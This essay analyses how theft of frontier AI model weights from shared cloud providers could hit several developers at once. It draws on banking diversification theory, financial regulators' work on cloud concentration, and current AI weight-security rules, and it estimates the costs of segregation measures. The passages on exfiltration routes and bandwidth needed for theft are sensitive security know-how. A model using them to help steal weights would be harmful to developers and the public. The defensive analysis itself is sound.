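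He was apparently too quick to assume that Microsoft's data centres had Claude's weights, since the version Microsoft first sold ran on infrastructure that Anthropic hosted. Azure's own machines now run some Claude models, so his worry about Microsoft is more relevant than when he raised it. He tentatively believed that Microsoft's security was substantially worse than Amazon's or Google's, and the US review board's criticism of Microsoft after the 2023 email intrusion gives that belief some support. If he is right, a thief who can choose among the three will start with Microsoft, and Anthropic's decision to run only some of its models there looks sensible.

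### A parallel in the theory of banking

Banks face a related problem when they spread their investments. Wagner (2010), in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*, showed that doing so makes each bank less likely to fail but makes a crisis that hits all of them more likely, because banks that spread their investments in the same way end up owning the same assets.

His model has two banks with one asset each. An asset's value is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and an upper limit s, and the two values are independent. A bank fails if what it owns is worth less than d. Each bank therefore fails with probability d/s, and both fail with probability (d/s)².

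If the two banks now swap half of their assets with each other, both own the same mixture, so they fail together whenever the two assets average less than d. *How dark is the dark side of diversification?* (Cadenas, Gzyl and Park, 2020) gives the probability of this as 2(d/s)². If d is a tenth of s, the swap cuts each bank's own risk from 10% to 2% but doubles the risk of a joint failure from 1% to 2%.

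A smaller swap gives most of the benefit with a smaller rise in joint risk. If each bank exchanges only a fifth of its asset, its own risk is 3.1% and the joint risk is 1.25%, according to the same paper's formulas. Wagner therefore concluded that full diversification is undesirable when a general crisis has costs of its own.

The table compares Wagner's two banks with the three developers, before and after the banks diversify fully across investments and the developers across clouds. The developers' figures assume that providers fail or are breached independently of one another, and that a thief who breaches a provider can reach all the weights stored there.

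| Case | Own risk, apart | Own risk, spread | Joint risk, apart | Joint risk, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure of Wagner's banks | 10% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Outage of developers' services | 2% | 0.0008% | 0.0008% | 0.0008% |
| Theft of developers' weights | 2% | 5.9% | 0.0008% | 5.9% |

In every row, spreading makes the institutions alike, so whatever hits one hits them all. Wagner's banks accept a higher joint risk in exchange for a lower risk of their own. Developers worried about outages do better than the banks, because their own risk falls and the joint risk stays the same. For theft, both risks rise, because a developer that copies its weights to a second provider can still lose all of them at the first, while a bank that swaps half its asset can no longer lose that half.

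Cadenas and colleagues object that Wagner's conclusion depends on his measure of risk. Banks commonly use value at risk, the loss they should exceed only with some small probability, and by that measure spreading can make the whole system safer. The objection is reasonable for banks, but it doesn't justify overlapping hosting. Compared with exclusive hosting, overlap leaves the chance of at least one theft unchanged and raises both the expected number of thefts and the chance of losing everything.

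Whether diversification helps also depends on the size of the shocks. *Towards a Proper Assignment of Systemic Risk* (Loepfe, Cabrales and Sánchez, 2013) found that diversification in its network models became harmful once only about 2% of shocks came from a fat-tailed distribution, in which enormous losses are not very rare. Connected banks can share a small loss, but a huge one can bring them all down. Weight theft is closer to the huge loss, because a thief who gets a working copy has the whole model.

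Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden (2011), in *Diversification disasters*, found that the best amount of risk-sharing for each financial firm can be too much for society. Something similar probably applies to overlapping hosting, since the developer gets the sales and uptime while much of the harm from a joint theft falls on other people. But firms in that model spread their risks to protect themselves, whereas a developer that adds a host makes theft of its own weights more likely. The developer therefore has some reason to limit the number of hosts even if it ignores the harm to others.

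## How financial regulators study cloud concentration, and what carries over to AI

Banks depend on the same three hyperscalers as frontier developers, and financial regulators have spent years studying that dependence. They call the problem concentration risk, which arises when many firms depend on one or a few suppliers. The EU and the UK now supervise Amazon, Google and Microsoft directly because of this risk. No AI rule requires similar supervision for model weights, though the EU's comes closest.

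### The US Treasury's 2023 report

The main American study is the Treasury's *The Financial Services Sector's Adoption of Cloud Services*, published in February 2023. Nine other regulatory bodies helped write it, all members of a committee of 18 that the Treasury chairs. They drew on what regulators already knew and met 48 outside organisations, from JPMorgan Chase to Santa Cruz County Bank. Amazon, Microsoft and IBM are listed as participants, but Google isn't. Because the Treasury promised not to attribute remarks, the report is better evidence of what banks found difficult than of how exposed they were. It set no new rules and took no position on whether banks should use the cloud.

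The Treasury identified six challenges:

1. Banks could not always get enough information from providers to judge the risks.
2. Too few people knew how to set up cloud services safely, and the tools were hard to use.
3. A fault at a provider could disrupt its customers.
4. The market had only a few large providers, so one incident could affect many banks.
5. Those providers had the upper hand in contract negotiations.
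6. Countries regulated the cloud in different and sometimes conflicting ways.

Institutions complained that they lacked basic information. Some learned how many data centres they relied on only when something went wrong at the provider. Others wanted the actual results of security tests, or wanted to know which other services a given cloud service depended on. Providers answered that repeated physical audits gave little extra assurance and were hard to accommodate in buildings that many tenants share.

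In discussing skills, the Treasury cited industry research in which customers' cloud setup mistakes were the most common cause of data breaches. In a 2019 case, an attacker scanned Amazon's customers for common mistakes and exploited them at about 30 customers. As in the later Snowflake thefts, the attacker used one method on many victims without breaching the provider.

Some of the incidents in the report did start with the provider. In March 2021, a faulty update to Microsoft's login system caused a nearly global outage because almost all of the company's cloud services relied on that system. The Treasury called such systems "lynchpin services". The same login system, now called Entra ID, had the flaw Mollema found in 2025, which could have let an intruder into almost any tenant. When bank regulators ask which login system everyone depends on, they are therefore asking the right question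 about weight theft too.

The Treasury also pointed out that a provider usually fixes a flaw in its own systems for all its customers or for none. When the Log4j flaw in widely used software became public in December 2021, customers of several clouds stayed exposed until their providers fixed it. Customers who share a provider are exposed to such a flaw for the same period, however good their own security teams are.

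### Why the Treasury couldn't measure the exposure

By one estimate the Treasury cited, Amazon had nearly 39% of the world market for rented computing infrastructure in 2021, Microsoft 21%, Alibaba 10%, Google 7% and Huawei 5%. Those shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of between 2,100 and 2,250. That was below the 2,500 threshold for a highly concentrated market in the US merger guidelines of the time, but it is above the 1,800 threshold set in December 2023. The index would probably be higher for American banks alone, which mostly use the three American companies. But the Treasury wrote that the mere presence of large providers was not necessarily a problem, and that the risk depended on what each institution used the cloud for.

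To learn that, regulators would have had to add up the important uses across the whole sector, and the Treasury gave three reasons why they couldn't: banks and regulators had no common definition of a critical cloud service, they had no reliable way to measure concentration, and each agency had different powers to collect data, so none could see the whole sector. The EU and the UK had tried keeping registers of suppliers but hadn't found a way to avoid recording too many relationships or too few. In its announcement of the report, *New Treasury Report Assesses Opportunities, Challenges Facing Financial Sector Cloud-Based Technology Adoption* (2023), the Treasury could say only that concentration "likely exists" across banking, securities and insurance.

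The report is mostly about outages. It mentions that a data breach at a hyperscaler could affect several institutions, but the examples that follow are all service interruptions that affect one institution the financial system can't do without, many smaller institutions, or a service that many firms need for critical work. This emphasis makes sense for banking, where a day-long payment outage does obvious harm. But because the report focuses on outages, each of its remedies needs checking before anyone applies it to theft.

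Even large banks had trouble getting good contracts, and smaller banks had even less room to negotiate. One early customer received a draft that let the provider end the service without notice, and eventually negotiated a notice period. Audit rights were hard to obtain, though some institutions thought European rules requiring them had helped banks there. Another institution asked who would hold the encryption keys after a customer left.

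The Treasury was sceptical about using several clouds as a safeguard. No institution reported being able to run its core operations on more than one public cloud at once, and few experts thought that a complex service could switch smoothly from one provider to another. The providers' incompatible login systems were a major obstacle. Most exit plans, which set out how a bank would leave a provider, assumed that leaving would take months or years. Some institutions preferred a single provider partly because several would be harder to oversee.

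That finding is now slightly out of date. Form3, a British payments company, says it runs its services across several clouds at once (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Frontier AI developers routinely do the same. A model is mostly one very large file plus the software to run it, and is much easier to duplicate than the interlocking systems a bank has built up over decades.

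### What the Treasury did next

The report promised a steering group, more exercises with industry, common definitions, and ways to measure dependence across the sector. The group began work in May 2023, according to *U.S. Department of the Treasury Kicks Off Public-Private Executive Steering Group* (2023). Its five co-chairs included the head of the bank PNC and Mastercard's chief security officer. Most of its six objectives concerned good practice and sharing information. The Treasury took on the hardest objective, deciding whether regulators' existing powers over cloud providers were sufficient and took account of systemic risk.

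In July 2024, the group published a set of documents for banks that were moving to the cloud. Its work included the *Shared Cloud Lexicon*, which supplies the common definitions that the 2023 report had found missing. The Treasury (2024) still planned to publish something on concentration risk later that year. Defining terms before measuring concentration was reasonable, but it was slow.

Some US financial regulators still have less power over providers than others. American Banker reported that the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), which brings together the heads of the main US financial regulators, had asked Congress to let more agencies examine their firms' outside suppliers. The council named the regulators of credit unions and of the housing lenders Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. It was still asking for such powers for the housing regulator in its 2025 annual report, according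 to the law firm Orrick (2025).

The council's attention has moved elsewhere. In December 2025, FSOC (2025) listed its priorities as artificial intelligence, households, market resilience and crisis preparedness. In remarks published by the US Treasury, the Treasury Secretary said the council was stressing the need for firms to manage cyber risks from their own suppliers. Firms should do that, but it can't solve cloud concentration, because no single firm can see how much other firms rely on the same providers.

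The Treasury's Office of Financial Research still treats suppliers as a weak point. Its *2025 Annual Report to Congress* warns that problems at a supplier can spread "to, from, and across customers". Spread across customers matters most for joint theft, where an intruder who gets in through one customer reaches the others.

### The argument that concentration is manageable

*Cloud Adoption in the Financial Sector and Concentration Risk* (Scott, Gulliver and colleagues, 2023), the main reply to the Treasury's report, came out two months after it. Scott, Gulliver and colleagues wrote the paper for the Program on International Financial Systems, a research body that the Harvard law professor Hal Scott founded in 1986. The paper states at the front that Amazon Web Services sponsors the Program. The Treasury had also interviewed the Program for its own report.

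Scott and colleagues argue that concentration risk is not new to finance or unique to the cloud, and that banks might not escape it by going back to their own machines. Tenants shared equipment before cloud computing existed, and a bank that mismanages its encryption keys is at risk wherever it keeps them. They therefore suggest that regulators ask how to manage the risk and weigh it against the benefits of scale. As an example of those benefits, they cite the serious flaws in Intel's chips that became public in January 2018. One of the large cloud companies had discovered the flaws, and the large providers quickly protected their customers.

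The sponsor has an interest in this conclusion, but much of the argument is sound. A frontier developer that left the cloud would still buy Nvidia's chips and run common software, and it would lose the help of the provider's large security team. But like much of the evidence on scale, the paper compares the cloud with a customer's own computers, so it is little help in deciding how to spread developers across the hyperscalers.

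The two reports also make similar recommendations. Scott and colleagues want regulators to define concentration risk clearly, specify the scenarios that concern them and collect data on who outsources what to whom. The Treasury wanted much the same. Their paper differs more in tone, giving more weight to the benefits of large providers and warning against applying uniform rules to every institution.

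### Europe and Britain supervise the providers

The EU has gone furthest. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires every bank, insurer and other covered firm to keep a register of its contracts for computing services. The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and markets collected these registers and used them to identify critical providers, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. The authorities consider how much damage a provider's failure would do, how important its customers are and how easily those customers could replace it. The first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU on Critical Third-Party Tech* (2026).

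One of the three authorities then oversees each provider. It can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. If a provider refuses to cooperate, the authority can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. It can't fine a provider for rejecting a recommendation, though as a last resort national regulators can order banks to stop using the service. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, reported doubts about how much control this gives European regulators over American cloud companies, even though the list includes some of those companies' EU subsidiaries.

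Besides the risk of outages, DORA's supervisors must assess how well a provider keeps data confidential and how it secures its buildings. Both are directly relevant to weight theft, although DORA's purpose is to protect financial firms.

The UK moved more slowly. Parliament passed the law in 2023 and the rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but they applied to nobody until 13 July 2026, when the UK Treasury designated the first "critical third parties", according to the timeline from the FCA, one of the regulators. These were the companies through which Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon and Oracle serve the UK. In November the Treasury added five more suppliers, including BlackRock and Bloomberg. Regulators can collect information from all nine, test their resilience, and make and enforce rules for them.

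British supervision covers only the services that these companies provide to finance, not their wider operations, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. It wouldn't cover a cluster where a developer trains models, but it might cover the login system that protects the cluster if banks depend on the same system. Financial supervision may therefore already be making frontier weights slightly safer, though unintentionally.

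The first figures from this reporting appeared in 2026. Suppliers caused a third of the computing failures in the EU's first annual DORA report, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). In November, the European Central Bank warned that an incident at one large supplier could hit many banks. About one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks had started with a supplier, and malicious acts made up a fairly small share of the major incidents, according to *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (EconoTimes, 2026). These figures show that dependence on suppliers has real effects, but they can't be used to estimate how often a spy could steal weights, because they mostly count accidents and include only incidents that somebody noticed.

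Regulators are also beginning to treat AI companies as suppliers to banks. In January 2026, a committee of the UK Parliament called on the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the nine named in November. In December, Seyfferth (2026) reported in *EU-Aufseher erwarten direkte Finanzaufsicht für KI-Firmen* that European supervisors expect AI firms to come directly under DORA. The main concern would be what happens to a bank when its AI supplier fails, but a supervisor of both OpenAI and Anthropic could also ask which clouds each company uses and compare the answers.

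### What would work for model weights

A register of cloud hosts would be easier to compile for model weights than for banks, because DORA covers thousands of firms with all kinds of contracts, while there are perhaps a dozen frontier developers. The Treasury struggled to define a critical use of the cloud, but for theft it is simply the storage of any complete copy of a leading model whose weights are secret. The register would need to record who controls the encryption keys for each copy and which of the provider's administration systems can reach it. Without those details, it would show only that two developers use the same provider.

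It should also cover the suppliers' own suppliers. The Treasury found that banks often depended on a hyperscaler indirectly, through a smaller company that rented from it. The same can happen with weights. Microsoft has rented machines from CoreWeave, so a developer that dealt only with Microsoft might have had a copy of its weights in a building that Microsoft didn't run.

A complete list of where the world's most valuable models are stored would be very useful to a thief, which is the obvious objection to compiling one. Regulators could reduce the danger, but not remove it, by leaving out street addresses and collecting the information rarely. Much of the basic information is already public because developers advertise which clouds sell their models. The details worth protecting are those about keys, administration systems and unreleased models.

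Such a register would show whether developers' risks are linked, which their own risk assessments can't. Three developers could each carefully estimate their yearly risk of weight theft at 2%, and a regulator who read their reports still couldn't tell whether joint theft was very unlikely or about as likely as a single theft. Each provider knows which developers it hosts, so a regulator could compile most of the register by asking a few companies. But a provider has little commercial reason to volunteer that its tenants' weights all depend on one system.

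Supervision of the provider also carries over, and may matter more for weights than for banks. A bank can reduce the harm from an outage with its own precautions, but no tenant could have blocked the Entra ID flaw by changing a setting. Somebody has to examine the provider's own systems, which may be difficult for a developer when the provider is also its competitor. Banks partly address this problem through pooled audits, in which several customers hire one auditor to inspect a provider for them all. OpenAI and Anthropic could do this without showing each other anything about their models, because the auditor would inspect Amazon's systems, not theirs.

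Joint exercises for model weights would need a different scenario from the one used in finance. In April 2022, the Treasury brought together large banks, cloud providers, regulators and police to discuss a hypothetical outage at a major provider. Participants concluded that they should keep existing lines of communication open and learn more about how an outage would affect the sector. The 2023 report added that the sector hadn't considered involving a cloud provider directly in its emergency plans. For weights, the exercise should begin with one developer noticing something odd in its logs, and measure how long it takes for the provider to warn the other developers and shut the intruder out. In the Storm-0558 case, Microsoft took nine days to disable the stolen key. An exercise would be cheap and might expose the contract clause or missing phone number that causes such a delay.

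Frontier developers are better placed than banks to get good contract terms. A company that plans to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing can presumably insist on audit rights, control of its own keys and prompt warning of any intrusion into shared systems. While chips are scarce, though, its leverage is limited, and Anthropic has warned investors that its suppliers could put their own needs first. Outsiders haven't seen the security terms, so a regulator might usefully ask for them.

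Much of the rest of financial regulation is about getting a service running again, which does little against theft. A bank can repair most of the damage by restoring its records from a backup, but a developer whose weights are stolen still has them, so a backup doesn't help and is one more copy to steal. An exit plan lets a developer leave a provider after a breach, but it doesn't get the stolen copy back. Exit plans can help a little before a breach. A developer that leaves a provider, or retires a model there, should make sure that the provider deletes the old copies and the keys to them.

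Financial rules also rely on incident reports. These reports would work less well for model weights because a developer may never discover a theft, so regulators would have to judge cloud providers mainly by inspecting their defences.

### Whether AI rules ask where the weights are

Rules for AI developers have begun to cover weight security, but they treat each developer separately. The table compares the three main ones.

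| Rule | What it requires on weight security | When a developer must report a theft | Does it ask where weights are? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Specific protections for unpublished weights | Within five days, for a serious breach | Yes, in the developer's own register |
| California's SB 53 | A published account of how the developer secures unreleased weights | Within 15 days, if the theft led to death or injury | No |
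| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Within 72 hours, for incidents that the law covers | No |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The Code of Practice, published by the European Commission in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

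A developer that follows the Code states which attackers it means to stop, and these must include insiders, as well as outsiders who don't work for a state. It encrypts stored weights, restricts who can enter the data centres that hold them and uses confidential computing where appropriate. It also keeps a secure internal register of every device and location where it stores unpublished weights.

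That register is close to what a regulator would need. The Code doesn't require developers to send it to the Commission's AI Office, which oversees these models, and has no provision for comparing one developer's register with another's. But the AI Act lets the Commission request information from developers, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine those that refuse. With a few requests, the Commission could probably map which developers share providers better than any outsider has. If two developers discovered thefts in the same week, it would also receive both reports and might notice before either developer that they shared a provider.

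California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders or outsiders. They can do this without naming any cloud provider. The law's duty to report stolen weights applies only if the theft leads to injury. A spy who copies a model and uses it quietly causes no injury that anyone could trace to the theft, so the developer might never have to report it under that rule. Starting in 2027, California's emergency services office will publish yearly summaries of the incidents reported to it, but with the details combined and anonymised.

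New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. Its main requirements resemble California's, but it creates an AI office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. That department regulates banks and insurers, and has required them since 2017 to manage the security of their outside suppliers. It has the most relevant experience of any American regulator for applying the idea of concentration risk to AI, though the Act doesn't require it to do so.

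The main federal commitments are voluntary. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. They did so under the White House accord of September 2026, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could include a question about hosting. However, Amazon and Microsoft are not among the six, so audits limited to the signatories would cover companies that use those two clouds but not the cloud providers themselves.

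*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three larger proposals before Congress. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The draft SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. None of these main powers concerns where weights are stored. But any of the three bills would put one agency in contact with all the leading developers, whereas the Treasury found that no single agency could see the whole financial sector. To learn about shared hosting, the new regulator would also need to collect information from cloud providers.

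## What it would cost to separate developers inside one provider

Segregation, which means giving each developer separate keys, hardware, sites or staff, can make joint theft harder even when developers share a provider. The cheapest step, giving each developer its own accounts, costs little more than staff time. The most expensive is a separate cloud with its own administrators, such as the one Amazon opened in Germany in January 2026.

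A step lowers reach if it makes crossing between tenants, getting the weights in usable form or moving them out harder. Of the steps in the table, only separate sites might also force a thief to break in more than once. The table's order is approximate because the costs depend on what a developer already has.

| Step | Shared cause it removes | What developers still share | Effect on reach | Main cost |
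|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts and keys | One stolen password that opens several tenants' files | The provider's login and key systems | Little, once an intruder is in those systems | Staff time |
| Keys the provider can't use | The provider's ability to decrypt stored weights | Machines and staff that handle running models | Stored copies become useless to a thief | Outages if the key service fails |
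| Reserved hardware | Flaws that let one tenant spy on another on the same machine | Administration systems, firmware and staff | Crossing is harder | Little, for a developer that rents whole machines |
| Encrypted computation | The provider's access to weights in memory | The chip's design and its flaws | Running copies are harder to read | About 1–3% of serving speed, at best |
| Developer-run limits on outgoing data | Reliance on the provider's monitoring | The provider's management network | Exit is slower | Disputed |
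| Separate sites and staff | The provider's login system and administrators | Software and updates | Crossing is much harder | Roughly 4–18% on published prices |

### Keys and reserved machines

Separate accounts would not have stopped the forged login tokens used in the 2023 Microsoft intrusion. Stored copies of model weights are safer if the developer keeps the encryption keys in its own hardware and approves each use of them without relying on the provider's login system.

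The main drawback of the developer holding the keys is probably lower reliability. If the key service goes down, no new machine can load the model, and if the developer loses the keys, it loses every copy that depends on them. Developer-held keys are also hard to combine with resale, because a provider that runs a model itself needs some way to load the weights.

Reserved hardware is cheap for frontier developers because they already rent in bulk. The smallest unit of Nvidia's B200 chips listed in AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* is a set of eight, probably a whole server, for $98.84 an hour.

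### Encrypted computation on AI chips

Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights while a model runs, even from whoever controls the underlying operating system. When the machine starts, its hardware signs a record of the software it has loaded. The developer's key service can check that record and release the decryption key only if the developer has approved that software. The weights then stay in protected memory, and all data sent between chips is encrypted.

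An intruder with the provider's administrator rights could still switch the machine off, but couldn't read its memory or get the key by starting different software. The protection is weaker if the approved software belongs to the provider, as it may in a resale catalogue.

The speed penalty has fallen a great deal, though the tests differ too much for a strict comparison.

| Test | Nvidia chips | Work | Penalty |
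|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, January 2025 | Four | Training | 8.68 times as long per step, on average |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues, May 2025 | One H100 | Serving several models in turn | 31–41% less output |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | One H100 | Serving one model | 15–17.5% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid, 2026 | One B200, untuned | Serving one model | 34–39% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid, 2026 | Four or eight B200s, tuned | Serving one model | About 1.5–3% less output |
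| Asad and Grunseid, 2026 | Eight B200s | Training | About 10–13% longer per step |

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the earliest of these tests, found that the chips spent most of the extra time encrypting and checking the many small messages they sent each other. Sending fewer, larger messages helped, but GPT-2-XL, a small model by current standards, still took three times as long to train as it did without protection.

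Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, kept swapping models in and out of memory, which is slow when the chip has to decrypt each one. That is a problem for a catalogue with many rarely used models, but not for a popular model that stays loaded. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, kept one model loaded on a machine in Google's cloud. They advise setting aside 15–25% extra capacity to begin with. (The table measures both H100 penalties against normal output. The papers give larger percentages because they divide by the slower, encrypted figure.)

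Asad and Grunseid (2026) report the lowest figures in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They ran each job with and without protection on the same machine. Protection added about 12 microseconds to each command sent to a chip, and the delays add up because ordinary serving software sends so many commands. Protection also left the chip idle while data was copied back. Bundling the commands and moving the copying into the background brought the penalty on one chip below 1%. Encrypting the traffic between chips adds overhead that software can't remove, which is why the penalty for training remains high.

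A frontier developer should be able to do that tuning, but it would be unwise to budget for 1–3%. The penalty was about 14% in one test of short answers to long prompts. The eight B200s had about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory in total, slightly too little for Kimi K3, which needs 1.56 terabytes. On those chips, a model that size would have to run across two machines, and turning protection on blocks the fast direct route between machines. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the resulting slowdown, which could matter more for a training run on thousands of chips than anything they did measure.

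They also assumed that the chip's protection works, but a flaw in it could expose every developer that relies on it, across several providers. They work at Confidential.ai, which benefits if the technology looks affordable. All these tests used Nvidia chips, while Anthropic also runs its models on chips designed by Google and Amazon.

### Limits on outgoing data

A developer can also put a device at the edge of its machines that restricts how much data leaves and where it goes, so the developer would no longer depend on the provider to notice a theft.

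Serving text needs very little bandwidth. Asad and Grunseid's eight-chip machine produced about 2,500 tokens a second, or roughly 10 kilobytes of text. At that rate, copying out K3's weights would take about five years. But a thief who controlled 1,000 such machines could take a different part of the weights from each and have them all in under two days. Capping each machine's outgoing bandwidth is therefore not enough for a large service, and the developer also has to check that the traffic consists of answers to customers.

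IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* lists three routes for stealing weights: the main network, the separate network that staff use to manage the machines, and covert channels. The provider usually runs the management network on rented machines, so a developer that monitors only its own traffic could miss a theft through that network.

Some of RAND's experts thought these limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The disruption is probably smallest for a finished model that only answers questions. Training is harder because developers move huge files between machines and sometimes between sites.

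*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains the strictest published design, which is intended to stop the most capable states. According to an unofficial copy of the text, *Security Architecture*, the design confines each protected store of weights to one building and physically limits the bandwidth at its edge. Larger transfers between stores have to go on encrypted disks. The companion text *Open Questions* acknowledges that this could severely restrict or rule out training across distant sites.

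Limits that each developer runs for itself reduce joint theft more than they reduce single thefts. In the earlier example, where crossing and exit work against both of two developers or neither, a thief gets a given developer's weights one time in eight and both developers' weights one time in 16. Suppose each developer installs its own limit, which the thief beats one time in ten, independently of the other. The thief then gets a given developer's weights one time in 40, a fifth as often as before, and both developers' weights one time in 800, a fiftieth as often. Much of that extra benefit disappears if both developers buy the same device with the same flaw.

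### Government and sovereign clouds

Amazon's GovCloud gives some idea of what customers pay for a separate site. On AWS's price list for the third quarter of 2026, a B200 chip cost $12.87 an hour there and $12.355 in ordinary US regions, a premium of about 4%. The newer B300 had the same premium. But Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026) reported that ordinary prices had risen by about a fifth on 1 July, while GovCloud was exempt. If GovCloud's prices stayed the same, the premium was about 25% just before the increase. Such a large overnight change suggests that the premium reflects demand for chips more than the cost of segregation.

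CloudPrice's *GovCloud (US-East)* lists ordinary servers at an average of 17.8% above the price in Amazon's cheapest region. Capacity may be a bigger obstacle than price. Amazon lets GovCloud customers reserve up to 64 machines for up to six months (AWS, 2026), which is 512 chips if each machine has eight. A frontier developer would have to negotiate a much larger reservation.

GovCloud isn't completely separate from the rest of Amazon's cloud, either. According to AWS's *Newsletter Issue 04*, a customer who wants Claude Opus 4.8 there must first accept the licence through a linked commercial account. Accepting a licence doesn't give anyone access to the weights, but each connection is worth checking. Claude also runs in ordinary regions, so hosting it in GovCloud as well gives a thief one more place to look.

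Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud goes further. *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe* (2026) describes a cloud that is physically and logically separate, has its own login and billing systems, and is operated only by EU residents. Separate companies handle its infrastructure, certificates and staff, according to Techzine's *Is the AWS European Sovereign Cloud sovereign enough*.

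By 2040, Amazon expects to have spent over €7.8 billion on this separate cloud, according to PPC Land's *AWS launches European Sovereign Cloud to address data sovereignty concerns*. That is roughly €520 million a year, much of it presumably for buildings and servers that any cloud would need. *AWS European Sovereign Cloud (ESC)* (tecRacer, 2026) found prices about 15% higher than in Frankfurt. european.cloud found no premium, but its Frankfurt figures look like unconverted dollar prices, so 15% is the better estimate.

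None of this is a price for hosting frontier models. The sovereign cloud opened without GPUs, the chips that large models need, and without Claude in its catalogue. It still depends on its parent for updates and uses the same Nitro server design as the rest of AWS, so a flaw in shared software could affect both. Separate clouds can also be hard to sustain. Microsoft closed a similar German cloud in 2021 after weak demand and trouble running it, according to european.cloud.

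Fully separating OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's own models would require something like three sovereign clouds inside one company, because developers that moved into the same separate cloud would share it again.

### Don't reserved clusters already keep developers apart?

A frontier developer with a building full of reserved machines is arguably already segregated. No other customer can use a hypervisor flaw to spy on it from the same server, and its own staff decide who can log in.

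To make its European cloud independent, Amazon had to set up a separate workforce and separate systems for identity, permissions, billing and certificates, in addition to separate servers. A normal reserved cluster has its own servers but probably shares most of the rest with the provider's other customers, along with firmware updates and the management network. The flaw Mollema found in Microsoft's login system could have given an intruder control of a tenant's account even if the tenant had its own servers.

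A developer could test the claim by asking its provider which employees, accounts and update systems can affect both its cluster and a competitor's. If none can, the cluster is well segregated. If one administrator's account can change the software on both, the reserved hardware gives little protection against a breach of the provider.

### What developers have adopted, and RAND's cheaper advice

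Developers have said little in public about how far they have gone. Google has described how it hosts OpenAI's models, and Anthropic has said that protection is equal everywhere, but neither has said who can use the encryption keys. In October, the hosting Google described didn't yet include confidential computing. RAND's experts generally thought in 2024 that many organisations already had many of the simpler measures in place. That is plausible, but those measures don't help with shared administration systems.

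Some of RAND's best advice to developers, which needs no new hardware, is to keep weights in a small number of centrally managed places and stop employees from making further copies. Even a skilled intruder can't steal a copy that has been deleted. Keeping fewer copies is less convenient, however, and a developer that withdraws a model from a provider's catalogue may lose the customers who buy there.

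RAND also recommends that even authorised staff use the weights only through software that can't output them. This is hard because someone could run even a tool that outputs one weight at a time until they had the whole model. The experts disagreed about how many people should have access. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, and others called that unnecessary or unworkable.

### A break-even example

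Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, according to Forlini, a yearly rate of $22.4 billion. If segregation added 5% to that, it would cost $1.12 billion a year. If it also cut the yearly chance of a joint theft by one percentage point, it would pay for itself only if such a theft would do more than $112 billion of damage ($1.12 billion divided by 0.01).

Both assumptions matter a great deal, as the table shows.

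| Overhead | Yearly cost | Break-even loss if risk falls by 1 point | Break-even loss if risk falls by 0.1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.22 billion | $22 billion | $224 billion |
| 5% | $1.12 billion | $112 billion | $1.12 trillion |
| 13% | $2.91 billion | $291 billion | $2.91 trillion |

The 5% is a guess that lies between the measured penalties for serving and training. Anthropic's mix of the two may be different, and many of its chips aren't Nvidia's. The true cost would be higher if Anthropic couldn't buy chips to replace the lost capacity. It had about $2.07 in sales for every dollar it spent on computing that quarter, so losing 5% of its sales would cost about $2.3 billion a year and roughly double the break-even loss.

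The one-point reduction is even less certain, because there are no recorded joint thefts to estimate it from. It would be impossible if the initial risk were below 1%. If the yearly chance of joint theft is 0.2%, even perfect segregation at a 5% overhead breaks even only at $560 billion. However, the example leaves out single thefts. Encrypted computation would make those less likely too, which could by itself justify much of the cost.

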